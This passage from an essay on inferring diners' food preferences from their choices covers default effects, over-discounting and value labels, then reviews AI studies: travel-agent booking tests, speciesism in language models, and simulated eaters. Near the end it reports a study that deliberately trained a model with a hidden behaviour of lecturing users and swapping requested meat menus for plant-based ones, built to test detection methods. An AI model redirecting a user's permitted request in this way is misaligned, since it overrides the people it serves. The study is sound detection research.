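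A learner can also discount too much. The extreme case is the observer Thoma worries about, whose own values lead him to treat every meat lunch as a mistake. Out of 100 lunches in the usual canteen, he would count only the ten bean lunches, which all suggest that the diner prefers beans. He would reach the same conclusion about anyone who had ever eaten beans there.

Throwing out all 100 lunches because the default made the setting unfair would be the opposite mistake, since it would discard the ten times the diner went against both the default and his habit to get beans. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about people who rate AI systems' answers to help train them, objects to discounting whole situations for a similar reason: some people avoid the bias, and their answers get discounted too.

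Suppose the observer wants to know whether the diner prefers meat by £1 or beans by £1. In the usual canteen, a diner who prefers meat by £1 picks beans 10 per cent of the time, and one who prefers beans by £1 picks them 20 per cent of the time. So each bean lunch doubles the odds that he prefers beans, while each meat lunch multiplies those odds by 80/90, or about 0.89. Together, his 90 meat lunches and 10 bean lunches favour a preference for meat by about 39 to 1. If the observer counted only the bean lunches, they would favour a preference for beans by 1,024 to 1. The right correction still counts every meat lunch, but gives each one less weight than it seems to deserve.

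One way to check for either error is to show the diner what he has been eating and then let him set his own default for the next month. The model has probably discounted too little if he chooses less meat than it predicts, and too much if he chooses more. It also helps to run the model on people who are likely to differ, such as vegetarians and enthusiastic barbecuers, because a model that finds a hidden preference for beans in all of them only reflects the modeller's opinion.

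### Which terms count as values

Even a model that makes none of these errors can't say which of its terms express the diner's values. Removing the default and habit gave £1, but he might object to removing either. He may like having a settled lunch, or trust the cook to put the best dish forward. Depending on which pushes count as part of his preference, the same lunches give four answers:

| What counts as part of his preference | Value of meat over beans |
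|---|---|
| Neither the default nor habit | £1.00 |
| Habit only | £2.70 |
| The default only | £3.70 |
| Both | £5.40 |

All four fit the data equally well, because they contain the same numbers under different labels. A modeller who also removed taste, as a shallow reason to eat an animal, would get about −£1.50 in the case where the diner picked meat over the matching dish 35 per cent of the time. The diner would then seem to prefer avoiding meat. Shah and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality, and the data can't show which preferences are values either.

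More information has to come from another source, most obviously the diner. People often misjudge their reasons, as the coffee study showed, but a diner who is wrong about why he ate meat may still be the best authority on whether he wants to keep the default. His answer about the default would come closer to what Watson means by a value, though Arpaly might still say that what he does at the counter shows more about what he cares about.

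If he doesn't know either, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. Kleinberg et al. suggest something like this for their imaginary pantry, which would help its owner just by allowing for more than one explanation for the empty crisp packets.

### What AI systems assume about people and animals

AI systems already choose on people's behalf, often without knowing how the person feels about animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models as travel agents. The requests asked for an exciting or authentic outing and never mentioned animal welfare. Each model had to book one of six to eight options without asking questions. In Seville, for example, the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show.

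Picking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19 per cent of the time. These results don't show that the models misjudged their users, because the researchers wrote the requests so that the harmful option was the closest match. A traveller who asks for an authentic Seville spectacle may well want a bullfight. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to know what human travel agents book to distinguish a lack of concern for animals from ordinary attention to the request.

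The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the models' instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places. But the new instructions contained no information about the traveller. The models were following the company's values, so the improvement is not evidence that they had become better at inferring what the traveller cares about.

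The results also varied greatly between activities. Models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across 13 scenarios). The study didn't include meals, but if the pattern holds for food, a model might assume that customers have qualms about foie gras but not about chicken, because animal welfare is a larger part of how people discuss foie gras.

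The nearest evidence on farming comes from *Speciesism in AI* (2025), which found that language models are good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals but often judge those statements morally acceptable, especially when the animals are farmed. The paper suggests that the models picked this up from the societies that produced their training text. A meal planner that started from the same view would probably give the Thursday shopper's purchases too much weight as evidence of her preferences, because it would treat her as having no reason to feel conflicted about them.

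Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for eaters. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) simulates conversations about eating less meat, using the theory of planned behaviour to describe the people being persuaded. Such simulations are much cheaper than canteen trials. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well, but warns that predicting people's responses isn't the same as understanding their behaviour. If a simulated diner picked meat 90 per cent of the time, an observer would still have to work out why, just as with a real diner.

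An AI system can also discount people's food choices too much. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model to do this so they could test methods of detecting hidden behaviour. One training example is a request to plan the catering for a 25th anniversary party, with prime rib, smoked salmon and foie gras. The model learns to reply with a lecture on animal suffering and a plant-based menu. To see whether this behaviour carried over to ordinary requests, the researchers asked for things like a weeknight recipe for chicken thighs. Their scoring distinguishes offering an optional alternative from redirecting the request.

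The same distinction would be useful in a real meal planner. An article in Nautilus considers a household robot that cooks for a family of meat eaters. It argues that the robot shouldn't serve only vegan meals, because that would interfere with the family's autonomy, but that accepting without question their wish for as much factory-farmed meat as they like would also be ethically problematic. Offering the Thursday shopper a bean stew alongside her usual chicken would avoid both problems. If the app sometimes listed the stew first, her choices would also provide better evidence than another year of receipts.
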